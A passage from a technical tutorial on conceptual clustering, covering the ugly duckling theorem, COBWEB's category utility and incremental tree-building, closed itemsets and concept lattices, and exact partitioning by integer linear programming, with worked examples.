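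| Hatched first | yes | | |
| Did not hatch first | | yes | yes |
| Is yellow and did not hatch first | | yes | |
| Hatched first or is not yellow | yes | | yes |
| Is yellow or is not yellow | yes | yes | yes |
| Is yellow and is not yellow | | | |

Each bird satisfies four predicates, and every pair of birds shares exactly two. The ducklings share "is yellow" and the trivial predicate, which is true of everything. Duckling 1 and the cygnet share the trivial predicate and "hatched first or is not yellow". By this count, the ducklings are no more similar to each other than either is to the cygnet.

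Blumson gives the general argument in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*. Suppose there are n most specific predicates, such that every object satisfies exactly one of them. Every other predicate is equivalent to a list of these joined by "or", so there are 2ⁿ predicates. Two objects that differ both satisfy a predicate only if its list includes the specific predicate of each. The other n − 2 may be in the list or not, which gives 2ⁿ⁻² shared predicates. Another 2ⁿ⁻² are true of only the first object, and the same number are true of only the second. If similarity is the number of properties the two objects share divided by the number that at least one of them has, it is always 1/3.

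One reply is that "hatched first or is not yellow" isn't a real property and shouldn't count. Blumson finds that many ways of restricting which predicates count don't help. Leaving out predicates that nothing satisfies makes no difference, because no two objects share them. Counting only the most specific predicates makes all objects equally dissimilar, because no two different objects share any. Blumson instead proposes weighting shared properties by how natural or important they are.

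With weights, the birds fall into groups. If "is yellow" counts three times and everything else once, the similarity between the two ducklings rises to 4/8, and the similarity between the cygnet and either duckling falls to 2/8. If "did not hatch first" counts three times instead, Duckling 2 and the cygnet become the similar pair. The analyst can't determine the right weighting from the data alone, and has to base it on their purposes or on knowledge of the subject.

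In distance-based clustering, the analyst sets the weights by choosing the features and their scales, often without thinking of this as a decision about importance. In conceptual clustering, the analyst chooses the variables, the allowed forms of description and the ranking of criteria. For instance, an itemset language can express "is yellow" if yellow is an item, but it cannot express "hatched first or is not yellow" unless someone adds that as a separate item. These choices are easier to inspect than those in distance-based clustering, but the analyst still has to make them.

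The simplicity of a description depends on the same choice. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a more general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before it. In English, "green" is one word and "grue" needs a long definition, but the reverse would be true in a language whose basic terms were "grue" and a matching word for the opposite case. A program that selects groups whose descriptions have few conditions could therefore group the same objects differently if only its vocabulary changed.

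## Clusters described by probabilities in COBWEB

The eight patients in the previous section fell into two obvious groups, but no itemset could describe either group because no symptom occurred in all its members. A description can still capture such a group if it records the probability of each symptom within it. In the first group, fever, cough, headache and fatigue each have a probability of 0.75, and the four skin symptoms have a probability of 0.

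COBWEB, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Fisher, describes every cluster with probabilities. In *Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering*, Fisher (1987) counted it as conceptual clustering because it evaluates groups by their descriptions. Like CLUSTER/2, COBWEB builds a tree of disjoint groups, but each node holds a probabilistic concept, which lists attribute values and the probability of each among the node's objects.

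Fisher's examples use a slightly different set of five animals, with a fish in place of one amphibian. A node that contains the fish, the amphibian and the mammal has this description:

| Attribute | Probability of each value |
|---|---|
| Body covering | scales 0.33, moist skin 0.33, hair 0.33 |
| Heart chambers | two 0.33, three 0.33, four 0.33 |
| Body temperature | unregulated 0.67, regulated 0.33 |
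| Fertilisation | external 0.67, internal 0.33 |

The program stores counts and calculates the probabilities from them. When another animal joins the node, the program only has to add one to the relevant counts.

### Category utility

Fisher wanted clusters that help to predict unobserved features, whereas Michalski and Stepp wanted clusters that people could understand. Someone who recognises a tiger by its appearance, for example, can infer that it is dangerous. COBWEB therefore uses a single score, category utility, to choose between divisions. The psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter had proposed this score in 1985 to predict which level of a hierarchy people find most natural. For example, people recognise something as a bird faster than as an animal or a robin.

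For a division into K clusters C₁, …, C_K, the score is

CU = (1/K) Σₖ P(Cₖ) [Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ | Cₖ)² − Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ)²],

where P(Cₖ) is the cluster's share of the objects and Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ means that attribute i has its j-th value.

The squares come from guessing an object's attribute values, with each value guessed as often as it occurs. A value with probability p is guessed with probability p and is correct with probability p, so the chance of guessing it correctly is p × p. Adding up the squares gives the expected number of attributes guessed correctly. The bracket is therefore the expected number of extra correct guesses from knowing an object's cluster. Dividing by K allows comparison between divisions with different numbers of clusters.

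Suppose four objects have two binary attributes, with values (1,1), (1,1), (0,0) and (0,0). Over the whole set, every value has a probability of 0.5, so each attribute contributes 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the expected number of correct guesses, which is 1 in total. The table shows how much different divisions add to this number.

| Division | Correct guesses within each cluster | Category utility |
|---|---|---|
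| Identical objects together | 2 | (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| One (1,1) and one (0,0) in each cluster | 1 | 0 |
| Every object alone | 2 | (4 × ¼ × 1) / 4 = 0.25 |

Mixing the objects scores 0 because knowing the cluster doesn't help in guessing either attribute. Separating all four objects makes the guesses perfect but divides the gain by twice as many clusters. For the eight patients, the two natural groups score 1.125, while the four clusters that itemsets require score about 0.69.

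Fisher also derives the score from two properties of an attribute value. A value is predictable if most members of the cluster have it, and predictive if most objects that have it belong to the cluster. Among the five animals, an unregulated temperature is perfectly predictable for the fish but not very predictive of it, since the reptile and the amphibian have one too. Scales are both. Fisher multiplies the two probabilities together and weights the result by how common the value is. By Bayes' rule,

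P(A = V) × P(C | A = V) × P(A = V | C) = P(C) × P(A = V | C)²,

which is the squared term in the formula. Clusters with a high score therefore tend to have members that resemble each other and differ from everything else.

Recent versions often measure uncertainty with entropy instead of squared probabilities. Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan (2026), in *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation*, also leave out the division by K. Their formula gives two bits whether the four objects are grouped into the two pairs or all kept separate, so keeping identical objects together scores no higher than separating them.

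### Adding one object at a time

CLUSTER/2 needs all the objects at the start. COBWEB is incremental: it takes one object at a time and updates the tree. Each object enters at the root and moves down. At each level, the program considers four operations and uses category utility to choose between them:

1. Place the object in the existing class that suits it best.
2. Create a new class for it.
3. Merge the two classes that suit it best and put the object in the merged class. The original two become branches of the merged class.
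4. Split the class that suits it best, which means removing that class and moving its branches up a level, then look for a place again.

The user doesn't set K, because the program creates and removes classes as it goes.

In Fisher's example, the tree starts with the fish and the amphibian in separate classes. When the mammal arrives, creating a new class for it gives a category utility of 0.74, compared with 0.44 for putting it with either the fish or the amphibian. The bird then joins the mammal. When a second fish arrives, putting it with the first fish would give 0.71, but merging the fish and amphibian classes gives 0.79, so the program merges them.

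Merging helps when the early objects were unusually similar and the program separated them by differences that later look minor. Splitting can undo a merge that becomes unhelpful as more objects arrive.

Adding an object takes little computation. Fisher estimates it as roughly B² × log_B n × A × V, where B is the average number of branches at a node, n the number of objects already in the tree, A the number of attributes and V the average number of values per attribute. In Fisher's tests, B was between two and five. If B stays the same, adding an object to a tree of a million takes only twice as much computation as adding one to a tree of a thousand.

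### Why the order of arrival matters

The low cost comes from never reconsidering the whole division. COBWEB makes the best available change for the current object and moves on, so the same objects can produce different trees. Applying the four operations to four of Fisher's animals gives a different top level for each of these orders:

| Order of arrival | Classes at the top level | Category utility |
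|---|---|---|
| Fish, amphibian, mammal, bird | {fish}, {amphibian}, {mammal, bird} | 0.708 |
| Mammal, bird, fish, amphibian | {mammal}, {bird}, {fish, amphibian} | 0.625 |
| Fish, mammal, amphibian, bird | {fish, amphibian}, {mammal, bird} | 0.813 |

Only the last order leads to the best division. In the first order, the program would get a better division if, when the mammal arrives, it grouped the fish with the amphibian and put the mammal in its own class. None of the four operations allows this, because a merged class must also take the new object. In Fisher's example, adding a second fish corrects the mistake, but an analyst can't count on a suitable object arriving.

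Fisher studied this problem on four artificial datasets, each with a best division and a rival that the program might choose instead. COBWEB ran 20 times on each, with random samples of 50 objects. The further the rival's score fell below the best, the less often the program chose it. Fisher concluded that COBWEB misses the best division only when the one it finds predicts almost as well. Such misses matter less for prediction than for explanation, because two divisions with nearly equal scores can describe the data in quite different terms.

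Fisher returned to the problem in 1996 in *Iterative Optimization and Simplification of Hierarchical Clusterings*. Merging and splitting act only on neighbouring parts of the tree, so they rarely move a misplaced group far. One remedy is to build a tree, use it to reorder the objects so that consecutive ones are dissimilar, and build a new tree from that order. The third order in the table has this pattern. Another remedy is to remove whole clusters and sort them again from the root, since moving a group can improve the score even when moving any single member would lower it.

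### Tests of prediction

Fisher's main test used the 47 diseased soybean plants on which Michalski and Stepp had tested CLUSTER/2. Like CLUSTER/2, COBWEB recovered the four diseases without being given the diagnoses, although it needed three passes through the data to reach its final tree.

Fisher then added the diagnosis as a 36th attribute, treated like the others. After every fifth plant, he paused the learning and gave the program the remaining plants without their diagnoses. The program sorted each one down to the most similar plant in the tree and predicted that plant's disease. It was right 88 per cent of the time after five plants and 100 per cent after ten. Always guessing the most common disease would have been right 36 per cent of the time.

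Diagnosis was the easiest attribute to predict, because it depends on many of the others. When Fisher repeated the test for every attribute, the average accuracy was 87 per cent, against 74 per cent for guessing the most common value. Fisher's conference paper *Improving Inference Through Conceptual Clustering* gives 88 and 72 per cent instead. The more an attribute depended on the others, the more the tree helped (a correlation of 0.88). For four nearly independent attributes, the tree did worse than guessing the most common value.

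In *Conceptual Clustering, Learning from Examples, and Inference*, Fisher also compared the single COBWEB tree with 36 decision trees, each trained to predict one attribute. The COBWEB tree was about as accurate as the decision trees, or slightly more accurate. Fisher warned that the comparison might be unfair because the dataset was small and the decision trees had no protection against unusual cases.

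Unlike the early comparisons with numerical taxonomy, these results measure COBWEB's success in a way that doesn't depend on whether the researchers find a clustering sensible. They don't show whether a person could understand the clusters or make the same predictions from them.

### Reading a probabilistic description

Fisher's clearest example of what probabilities add is a tree of United States senators, based on 14 key votes from 1985. The top level separated conservatives from liberals, though the data didn't include party. No vote was unanimous in either cluster, so no itemset made of these votes could describe either one, but the probabilities still show how each cluster tended to vote. In the conservative cluster, 88 per cent supported aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and 90 per cent supported producing the MX missile. One node below this cluster contained eight of its ten Democrats,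 and the senators in that node differed from the rest of the cluster by opposing budget cuts, with a probability of 0.92.

The description doesn't provide a test of membership. Suppose a senator supported Contra aid but opposed the MX missile and the budget cuts. A reader can't tell from the percentages whether this senator is in the conservative cluster. As with centroids, the reader has to compare all the clusters, here by calculating the category utility with the senator in each.

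Some clusters do have such a test. All the soybean plants with charcoal rot shared seven of the listed values, and five of these, such as black discolouration inside the stem, occurred in no other plant. Any one of the five can therefore serve as a rule for membership in the cluster. Fisher argues that probabilistic descriptions include logical ones as a special case, and here the rule appears as probabilities of 1.

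Probabilities for individual items don't always reveal that a combination of items identifies a cluster exactly. In the eleven-transaction dataset from the first section, "has B, E and G" picks out exactly t5 and t6. A probabilistic concept gives each of the three items a probability of 1 in that cluster, but the items also occur elsewhere. Only 67 per cent of the transactions with B belong to the cluster, and the figures for E and G are 22 and 29 per cent.

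Fisher solves this by deriving a rule from the cluster's most characteristic values. For instance, a senator might count as conservative if they voted for at least two of three measures: Contra aid, a line-item veto and the Gramm-Rudman deficit law. Anyone can apply this rule, and it allows exceptions, as do the relaxed patterns described in a later section. However, COBWEB formed the cluster without using the rule, so the rule may classify some senators differently.

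A program could also set a minimum score for membership. Singaravadivelan and Langley (2026), in *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks*, note that COBWEB has no such threshold and add one in TRELLIS, a system that learns grammar. The threshold lets TRELLIS reject unfamiliar combinations of words. It makes membership a yes-or-no matter, but a reader would still have to calculate the score.

### COBWEB in 2025 and 2026

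Much recent work treats COBWEB as a model of human learning, for which graded membership is an advantage. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) compared a new version with results from classic psychology experiments. In one experiment, 32 people learned to sort geometric shapes into two categories. The program's predictions for the twelve shapes had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's average confidence ratings, compared with 0.91 for an established rival model.

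In another experiment, people at first misclassified exceptional items and learned them only after much practice. COBWEB reproduced this pattern only for some settings of a parameter, which the researchers adjusted after trying several values. With low settings, it classified the exceptions correctly from the start. The results show that COBWEB can behave as people do, but not that it predicts their behaviour in advance.

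Other researchers have applied COBWEB to much larger descriptions. *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (Barari, Kim and MacLellan, 2025) studies an image version in which each node stores the mean and standard deviation of every pixel, so a person can at least look at the node's average image. Merging and splitting still matter in this version, since fixing the shape of the tree without them lowered accuracy on all four image collections.

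COBWEB's clusters have no readable description when the attributes are embeddings, the long lists of numbers with which language models represent text. Gupta, Singaravadivelan and Wang (2025), in *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb*, built a tree over 10,000 questions and searched it for rewordings of 1,000 others. With one language model's embeddings, the right question was among the top five results 85.9 per cent of the time, against 86.8 per cent for a standard search without a tree. They present the path through the tree as a transparent rationale for each result, but every node on the path holds only averages and variances of unlabelled numbers, so the path shows which documents the program grouped together without showing what they have in common.

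In *CobwebTM*, Singaravadivelan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a program of the same name that finds topics in a stream of documents. It clusters the documents' embeddings first, then labels each node with words that are unusually frequent in its documents. On all three streams they tested, its topics had the highest final coherence, a measure of how closely a topic's words belong together. On tweets, it scored 0.74, against 0.67 for the next best method. They acknowledge that the order in which documents arrive still affects the tree. The labels are readable, but they are added after clustering and don't determine which documents belong to a topic. The program assigns documents by their embeddings, so a document can belong to a topic without containing any of its words.

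## Closed itemsets as cluster descriptions

CobwebTM forms its clusters first and labels them afterwards. Many recent conceptual clustering methods start from the descriptions instead. They list closed itemsets as candidate descriptions, then choose K of them whose covers divide the data, so each cluster's label is also its membership rule. Closed itemsets are enough because every other itemset has the same cover as a closed one.

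The theory of closed itemsets is part of formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that Rudolf Wille and colleagues in Darmstadt developed in the early 1980s. It studies tables of objects and yes-or-no attributes, and transaction data already fits this form, with transactions as the objects and items as the attributes.

### Two operators

Formal concept analysis relies on two operators. One is the cover, which leads from items to transactions. The other leads back, taking a set of transactions T and returning the items that they all share:

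shared(T) = {i : i ∈ t for every t ∈ T}.

The closure of an itemset is the set of items that all the transactions in its cover share:

closure(P) = shared(cover(P)).

In the eleven-transaction dataset from the first section, H occurs in t9, t10 and t11, which also share C, so {H} closes to {C, H}. D occurs only in t1, so {D} closes to all of t1, {A, B, D}. The four transactions with A have nothing else in common, so {A} closes to itself.

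An itemset is closed exactly when it equals its closure. A formal concept is a closed itemset together with its cover, such as {C, H} with t9, t10 and t11. The itemset is called the concept's intent, and the cover is called its extent.

The operators also show which groups of transactions have a description. For example, t1 and t5 share only B, but t6 has B too, so no itemset covers t1 and t5 without also covering t6. Eleven transactions can form 2,047 non-empty groups, but Ouali and colleagues count 18 closed itemsets in the dataset, so only 18 of those groups can be clusters.

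### Why the closed description is unique

Two different closed itemsets never have the same cover. Suppose that P and Q are both closed and that cover(P) = cover(Q). Then

P = shared(cover(P)) = shared(cover(Q)) = Q.

The outer equalities hold because P and Q are closed, and the middle one holds because P and Q have the same cover. Ben Hassine and Jabbour prove the result essentially this way, and note that it fails when a transaction may lack some of the items, as in the relaxed patterns of a later section.

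Each possible cluster therefore has exactly one closed description, which saves a lot of repeated work. Eight items form 255 non-empty itemsets, of which 37 occur in at least one of the eleven transactions. These 37 itemsets have only 18 different covers. Nine of the itemsets, from {C, F} to {C, F, G, H}, occur only in t11, so a program that considered all nine would consider the same cluster nine times.

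### The longest description or the shortest

The closed itemset is the longest itemset with a given cover. A minimal generator, at the other extreme, is an itemset that would cover more transactions if any one of its items were removed. A cluster can have several minimal generators.

| Transactions | Closed itemset | Minimal generators |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | {A, B, D} | {D} and {A, B} |
| t1 to t4 | {A} | {A} |
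| t5, t6 | {B, E, G} | {B, E} and {B, G} |
| t9, t10, t11 | {C, H} | {H} |
| t11 | {C, F, G, H} | {C, F}, {F, G}, {F, H} and {G, H} |

The longest and shortest descriptions are often the same, as with {A}. This is true of 11 of the 18 closed itemsets in the small dataset. *Experimental Study of Concise Representations of Concepts and Dependencies* (Buzmakov, Dudyrev and colleagues, 2022) examines data on episodes of the painter Bob Ross's television programme, limited to 20 attributes. Of the 1,048,576 possible sets of attributes, 112 are closed, and 67 of those are also minimal generators. The other 45 have 192 minimal generators between them.

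Li, Li and colleagues (2006), in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, argue for the shortest description. Under this principle, the best hypothesis minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data encoded using it. A closed itemset and its minimal generators cover the same transactions. Li and colleagues therefore treat L(D|H) as equal for all of them, so the shortest of these itemsets has the lowest total.

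The second term is equal only if the task is to record which transactions belong to the cluster. A longer description saves space when the task is to record their contents. For example, t5 and t6 both consist of B, E and G. Stating {B, E, G} once takes three items, whereas stating {B, E} once and then listing G for each transaction takes four. By this count, the closed itemset is never worse than a minimal generator, and it is better whenever it is longer and the cluster has at least two members.

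They also argue that shorter descriptions cope better with errors in the data, because a new member of the cluster is more likely to have two required items than ten. Suppose the clusters are described by {A, B, D}, {C, F, G, H} and {E}, and a new transaction has A and D but lacks B because of a recording error. It doesn't fit {A, B, D}, but it would fit the first cluster if the description were shortened to {D}. However, a new transaction with D and E would then fit both {D} and {E}, whereas with the longer description it fits only {E}. Shorter descriptions leave fewer new objects without a cluster but assign more of them to two clusters.

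Ben Hassine and Jabbour prefer larger itemsets because these describe the covered transactions more specifically. Some evidence suggests that readers don't mind the length. Fürnkranz (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgements from crowd workers and found no strong preference for short rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. The study measured how plausible the rules seemed, not how well people understood or could apply them.

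Someone who wants to know what the members of a cluster are like needs the closed itemset, since a minimal generator leaves out attributes they all share. Someone sorting objects by hand has less to check with a minimal generator. Both are easy to print together, for example as "has H (and, in this data, always C)".

### Listing the candidates

Ouali and colleagues generate their candidates with LCM, short for "Linear time Closed itemset Miner". Uno, Asai and colleagues, in *An Efficient Algorithm for Enumerating Closed Patterns in Transaction Databases*, designed it to find closed itemsets without first listing all the others. In outline, it works like this:

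1. Put the items in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, and start with the items that every transaction has (none, in the small dataset).
2. Add one new item that comes later in the order than the last item added, and take the closure.
3. If the closure brings in any new item that comes before the added one, discard the result.
4. Otherwise, record the result and repeat from step 2, starting with the new closed itemset.

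For example, adding H to the empty set gives {C, H}. Since C comes before H, LCM discards this result, but it finds {C, H} again by adding H to {C}. Similarly, it rejects {A, B, D} when it adds D to the empty set, and accepts it when it adds B to {A}. Uno and colleagues prove that LCM accepts each closed itemset by exactly one route, so it never records duplicates and doesn't need to store earlier results to avoid them.

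The time per closed itemset is at most proportional to the data size times the number of items. Methods that enumerate all frequent itemsets (those with at least a chosen support) have no such guarantee. Uno and colleagues construct databases in which the number of frequent itemsets grows exponentially, while the number of closed ones grows no faster than the square of the number of transactions.

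Janostik, Konecny and Krajča (2020) write in *LCM from FCA Point of View* that LCM is basically Close-by-One, an earlier algorithm from formal concept analysis, with added features that make it faster on sparse data, and that Uno most likely developed LCM independently.

An efficient algorithm can still produce a very long list of closed itemsets. The table gives the number that Ouali and colleagues report for four of their datasets. Density is the share of "yes" cells in the table of transactions and items. The soybean dataset here is larger than the set of 47 plants used in the earlier experiments.

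| Dataset | Transactions | Items | Density | Closed itemsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo-1 | 101 | 36 | 44% | 4,567 |
| Soybean | 630 | 50 | 32% | 31,759 |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 119 | 18% | 221,524 |
| Hepatitis | 137 | 68 | 50% | 3,788,341 |

The zoo animals have 4,567 closed itemsets, which is few compared with the roughly 69 billion itemsets that 36 items can form. But Hepatitis has 17 times as many closed itemsets as Mushroom, with about one-sixtieth of the transactions. Density probably explains much of the difference, because patients who each have half of the items share many different combinations of them.

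In the worst case, keeping only closed itemsets hardly reduces the number of candidates. Suppose 20 patients each have 19 of 20 symptoms, each lacking a different one. Every set of between one and 19 symptoms is then closed, which gives 1,048,574 candidates.

Analysts can shorten the list by setting a minimum support. Requiring at least two transactions leaves 15 of the 18 candidates in the small dataset. In 2024, Dudyrev, Zueva and colleagues, in *Clustering with Stable Pattern Concepts*, used a different filter called Δ-stability, which is the number of objects that a cluster loses if its description becomes slightly stricter:

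Δ(P) = support(P) − max support(Q), where Q runs over all itemsets that contain P and at least one more item.

The itemset {E} covers nine transactions, and the best-supported longer itemset, {E, G}, covers six, so Δ({E}) = 3. For {C}, Δ is 5 − 4 = 1. A high Δ suggests that the description marks a natural boundary, since adding any item to it makes the group much smaller.

Filtering can also remove candidates that a partition needs. For example, the three candidates that cover t1 each have a Δ of 1, so a threshold of 2 would leave no partition of the eleven transactions. This matters less to Dudyrev and colleagues, who accept clusterings that miss some objects and overlap a little. They consider some overlap natural, citing Pheasant Island, which belongs to France or Spain depending on the time of year.

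### Queries and association rules

Closed itemsets are useful even when they are not used to partition the data. They are a standard tool of knowledge discovery, the search for informative regularities in databases.

An analyst can use an itemset directly as a database query. A query for all transactions with C and H returns t9, t10 and t11. An analyst can also query the itemsets themselves. *A global constraint for closed itemset mining* (Maamar, Lazaar and colleagues, 2016) describes pattern mining as finding every itemset that satisfies a set of conditions, such as a minimum support, a minimum size or the presence of a certain item. In the small dataset, a query for closed itemsets that contain C and cover at least three transactions returns {C}, {C, E}, {C, G} and {C, H}.

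An itemset can also form one side of an association rule, a statement of the form "transactions with X tend to have Y". The rule's confidence is the share of transactions with X that also have Y:

confidence(X → Y) = support(X ∪ Y) / support(X).

The rule {C} → {H} has a confidence of 60 per cent (3/5), and {H} → {C} has a confidence of 100 per cent. A rule without exceptions, such as {H} → {C}, is an implication. Implications connect the short descriptions to the long ones. For example, {H} closes to {C, H} because {H} → {C} holds.

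The closed itemsets are enough to work out the confidence of any rule. *Closed-set-based Discovery of Bases of Association Rules* (2010) explains that their supports determine the supports of all the other frequent itemsets. The support of {E, H}, for instance, equals that of the closed itemset with the highest support that contains both items. This is {C, E, H}, which covers two transactions, so the support of {E, H} is also 2.

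A rule with 100 per cent confidence can still be unreliable. The implication {D} → {A, B} is supported by only one transaction, so a new transaction containing only D would refute it and change the closure of {D} from {A, B, D} to {D}. A long closed description of a small cluster may therefore include items that its members share only by chance.

### Browsing a concept lattice

The formal concepts of a dataset form a hierarchy called a concept lattice. One concept lies below another if its cover is part of the other's, so descriptions become longer and clusters smaller towards the bottom. A concept in a lattice can have several parents, unlike a node in the trees that COBWEB builds. For example, {C, E, G} lies directly below {C, E}, {C, G} and {E, G}.

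The lattice is therefore not a clustering. Transaction t7 belongs to seven of the 18 concepts, and an analyst who needs a partition still has to select concepts that do not overlap. The overlap helps exploration because the analyst can reach the same objects by different routes.

Galasso (2025), in *Formal Concept Analysis*, illustrates this kind of browsing with five data-modelling programs. One concept contains Astah and Magic Draw, which both run on Windows, Mac and Linux and support conceptual data models. Dropping the requirement for conceptual models adds MySQL Workbench. Keeping that requirement but dropping Mac and Linux adds Erwin and ER-Studio instead. Each step is the smallest change to the requirements that lets in more programs. No step drops Mac alone, because the programs that run on Mac are the same ones that run on Linux.

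Software engineers use such lattices to compare versions of a product. In one project that Galasso describes, researchers built a lattice from all the valid configurations of a product line. From the lattice they identified which features every configuration has, which none has and which exclude each other, then used these findings to restructure their model of the product line.

Browsing is harder when the concepts have no names. Gutierrez, Huchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis*, call such concepts "explainable by design" but point out that software often labels them with meaningless identifiers. In their pizzeria example, "CIng11" labels the concept that covers shallots, mushrooms, tomatoes and aubergines, which share the attributes "vegetarian" and "vegan". They ask a large language model to suggest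 names, and they control what information it receives, such as the concept's attributes, its objects or its neighbours in the lattice.

The suggested names vary with that information. A good name also depends on its purpose, since a short name suits browsing but a data model may need a longer, more precise one. The example is a proof of concept on a very small dataset. A name such as "vegan ingredients" is easier to remember than an itemset, but it is safe to use only while the itemset is kept as the test of membership.

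The same example uses an extension called relational concept analysis, which can describe objects through their relations to other objects. Two of the pizzas have no ingredient in common, but all the ingredients of both are vegan. The extension turns "contains only vegan ingredients" into an attribute that the two pizzas share. CLUSTER/2 was restricted to flat lists of attributes, and the extension partly removes that restriction.

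### Numerical data

Itemsets require numeric attributes to be divided into bands, a step called discretisation, which discards information. If the bands for age are "under 30" and "30 to 59", people aged 30 and 59 share an age item, but people aged 29 and 30 do not. No closed itemset can contain an age condition that fits both the 29-year-old and the 30-year-old, however similar they are.

One alternative is to search the numbers directly. *Enumerating all maximal biclusters in numerical datasets* (Veroneze, Banerjee and Von Zuben, 2014) generalises an algorithm from formal concept analysis to find groups whose values differ by no more than a chosen limit on each of a set of attributes. For the six ages in the first section and a limit of four years, the largest such groups are 21, 23 and 25, then 60 and 64, then 64 and 68. The analyst has to choose a limit instead of boundaries, and the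 64-year-old belongs to two groups.

Pattern structures keep the two operators but let descriptions take other forms, such as intervals. The cover of an interval is the set of objects whose values lie inside it. The shared description of several objects is the smallest interval that contains all their values. If the interval from 20 to 30 covers people aged 21, 23 and 25, its closure is the interval from 21 to 25. With several numeric attributes, a description has one interval for each. The uniqueness proof still holds because it depends only on the two operators.

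The data now determine the boundaries, but there are many more candidate intervals. An attribute with n different values has n(n + 1)/2 closed intervals, which is 21 for the six ages and 5,050 for 100 different values. Combining several attributes can multiply these numbers. To limit the computation and make the descriptions more stable, Dudyrev and colleagues allow only 11 evenly spaced boundaries per attribute, which leaves 66 intervals. This brings back some discretisation, but it is milder than fixed bands because an interval can extend across a boundary. For example, people aged 29 and 31 can share a description even if there is a boundary at 30.

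## Choosing the best partition by exact optimisation

Ouali and colleagues use exact optimisation to choose K closed itemsets that together form a partition. Their method finds a partition with the best possible score, or proves that no partition with K clusters exists. CLUSTER/2 and COBWEB do not guarantee this.

### The integer linear programming model

Integer linear programming (ILP) finds the best whole-number values for a set of variables. The score must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of the variables, and the constraints must be linear too. Ouali and colleagues give every closed itemset P a variable x(P), which is 1 if P describes one of the clusters and 0 if it doesn't. They also give P a fixed value v(P), such as its number of items. The problem is then to maximise (or minimise)

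Σ v(P) × x(P)

under three constraints:

1. for each transaction t, the sum of x(P) over the closed itemsets that cover t is 1;
2. the sum of x(P) over all the closed itemsets is K;
3. every x(P) is 0 or 1.

In the eleven-transaction dataset, three closed itemsets cover t1, so its equation is

x({A}) + x({B}) + x({A, B, D}) = 1.

Choosing both {A} and {B} would make the sum 2, and choosing none of the three would make it 0, so equations of this kind rule out overlaps and omissions. The model for this dataset has 18 variables and 12 equations, one for each transaction and one for K.

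Chabert and Solnon (2020) point out in *A Global Constraint for the Exact Cover Problem* that airlines face the same kind of problem when they schedule crews. Flights correspond to transactions, possible crew rotas correspond to itemsets, and each flight needs exactly one crew. Conceptual clustering can therefore borrow solvers built for industrial planning, such as CPLEX, which Ouali and colleagues use.

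The model can only use scores that are a sum of one term per cluster. Category utility, the score that COBWEB uses, has this form when K is fixed, because each cluster's term depends only on its own members and on the whole dataset. The model can't use the inter-cluster difference in CLUSTER/2, because it compares the descriptions of two clusters at a time.

### What the scores reward

Ouali and colleagues test two scores. One is the total length of the descriptions, which they maximise. The other is diversity, which they minimise and which is the total number of items that transactions have beyond their cluster's description. For instance, t2 consists of A, E and F, so it adds 2 to the diversity if it belongs to the cluster described by {E}.

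The table compares the three partitions that exist for K = 3. The last two columns show other scores that an analyst might use.

| Descriptions | Members | Total length | Diversity | Smallest cluster | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, D}, {C, F, G, H}, {E} | 1, 1, 9 | 8 | 18 | 1 | 0.37 |
| {B}, {C}, {A, E} | 3, 5, 3 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 0.51 |
| {A}, {C}, {B, E, G} | 4, 5, 2 | 5 | 19 | 2 | 0.51 |

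Optimising total length and optimising diversity both give the partition with clusters of 1, 1 and 9 transactions, but for different reasons. Total length counts each description once, however many transactions it covers. The description of a single-transaction cluster includes every item in that transaction, so the two smallest clusters contribute seven of the eight items. The description of the other nine transactions contains only E.

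Diversity takes the number of members into account. The eleven transactions contain 34 items, so leaving out as few as possible is the same as accounting for as many as possible. The three partitions account for 16, 14 and 15 items. The first is best by one item because E is so common that a description consisting only of E accounts for nine items.

Ouali and colleagues suggest requiring at least two members per cluster. This excludes the first partition, and {A}, {C} and {B, E, G} is then the best partition on both scores. Guns, Nijssen and De Raedt, in *k-Pattern Set Mining under Constraints*, instead propose making the smallest cluster as large as possible, which selects {B}, {C} and {A, E}. Each of the three partitions is therefore optimal under some reasonable rule.

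Two of the partitions have exactly the same category utility, but they put six of the eleven transactions under different descriptions. A solver would normally return only one of them, without indicating that the other is equally good. To look for ties, the analyst can forbid the partition already found and solve again. For example, the constraint x({A}) + x({C}) + x({B, E, G}) ≤ 2 excludes that combination and no other partition with K = 3.

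On real data, Ouali and colleagues found that total length similarly tended to produce one or a few large clusters and many small ones. Diversity gave more balanced clusters on most of the datasets, so the small example probably makes diversity look worse than it is.

### Why the problem is hard

The Hepatitis dataset has about 3.8 million closed itemsets, so there are roughly nine billion billion ways to choose three of them, too many for any computer to test. An earlier paper, *Constraint Programming for Multi-criteria Conceptual Clustering*, classes the problem as NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed partition, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one, if it exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the data, and there may be no such algorithm.

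Choosing the best partition is a form of exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some subsets in a given collection together include every element exactly once. Richard Karp proved exact cover NP-complete in 1972.

The problem remains hard even if the subsets must be covers of itemsets. Suppose 30 people belong to many overlapping teams of three, and an organiser wants to pick ten teams that include everyone exactly once. This version of exact cover is also NP-complete. It becomes a conceptual clustering problem if each person is a transaction and each team is an item that its members have. An itemset with one team covers three people, and an itemset with several teams covers only the people who belong to all of them. Ten clusters can include all 30 people only if each has three members, so each must be a whole team. A fast method for conceptual clustering would therefore solve the organiser's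 problem quickly.

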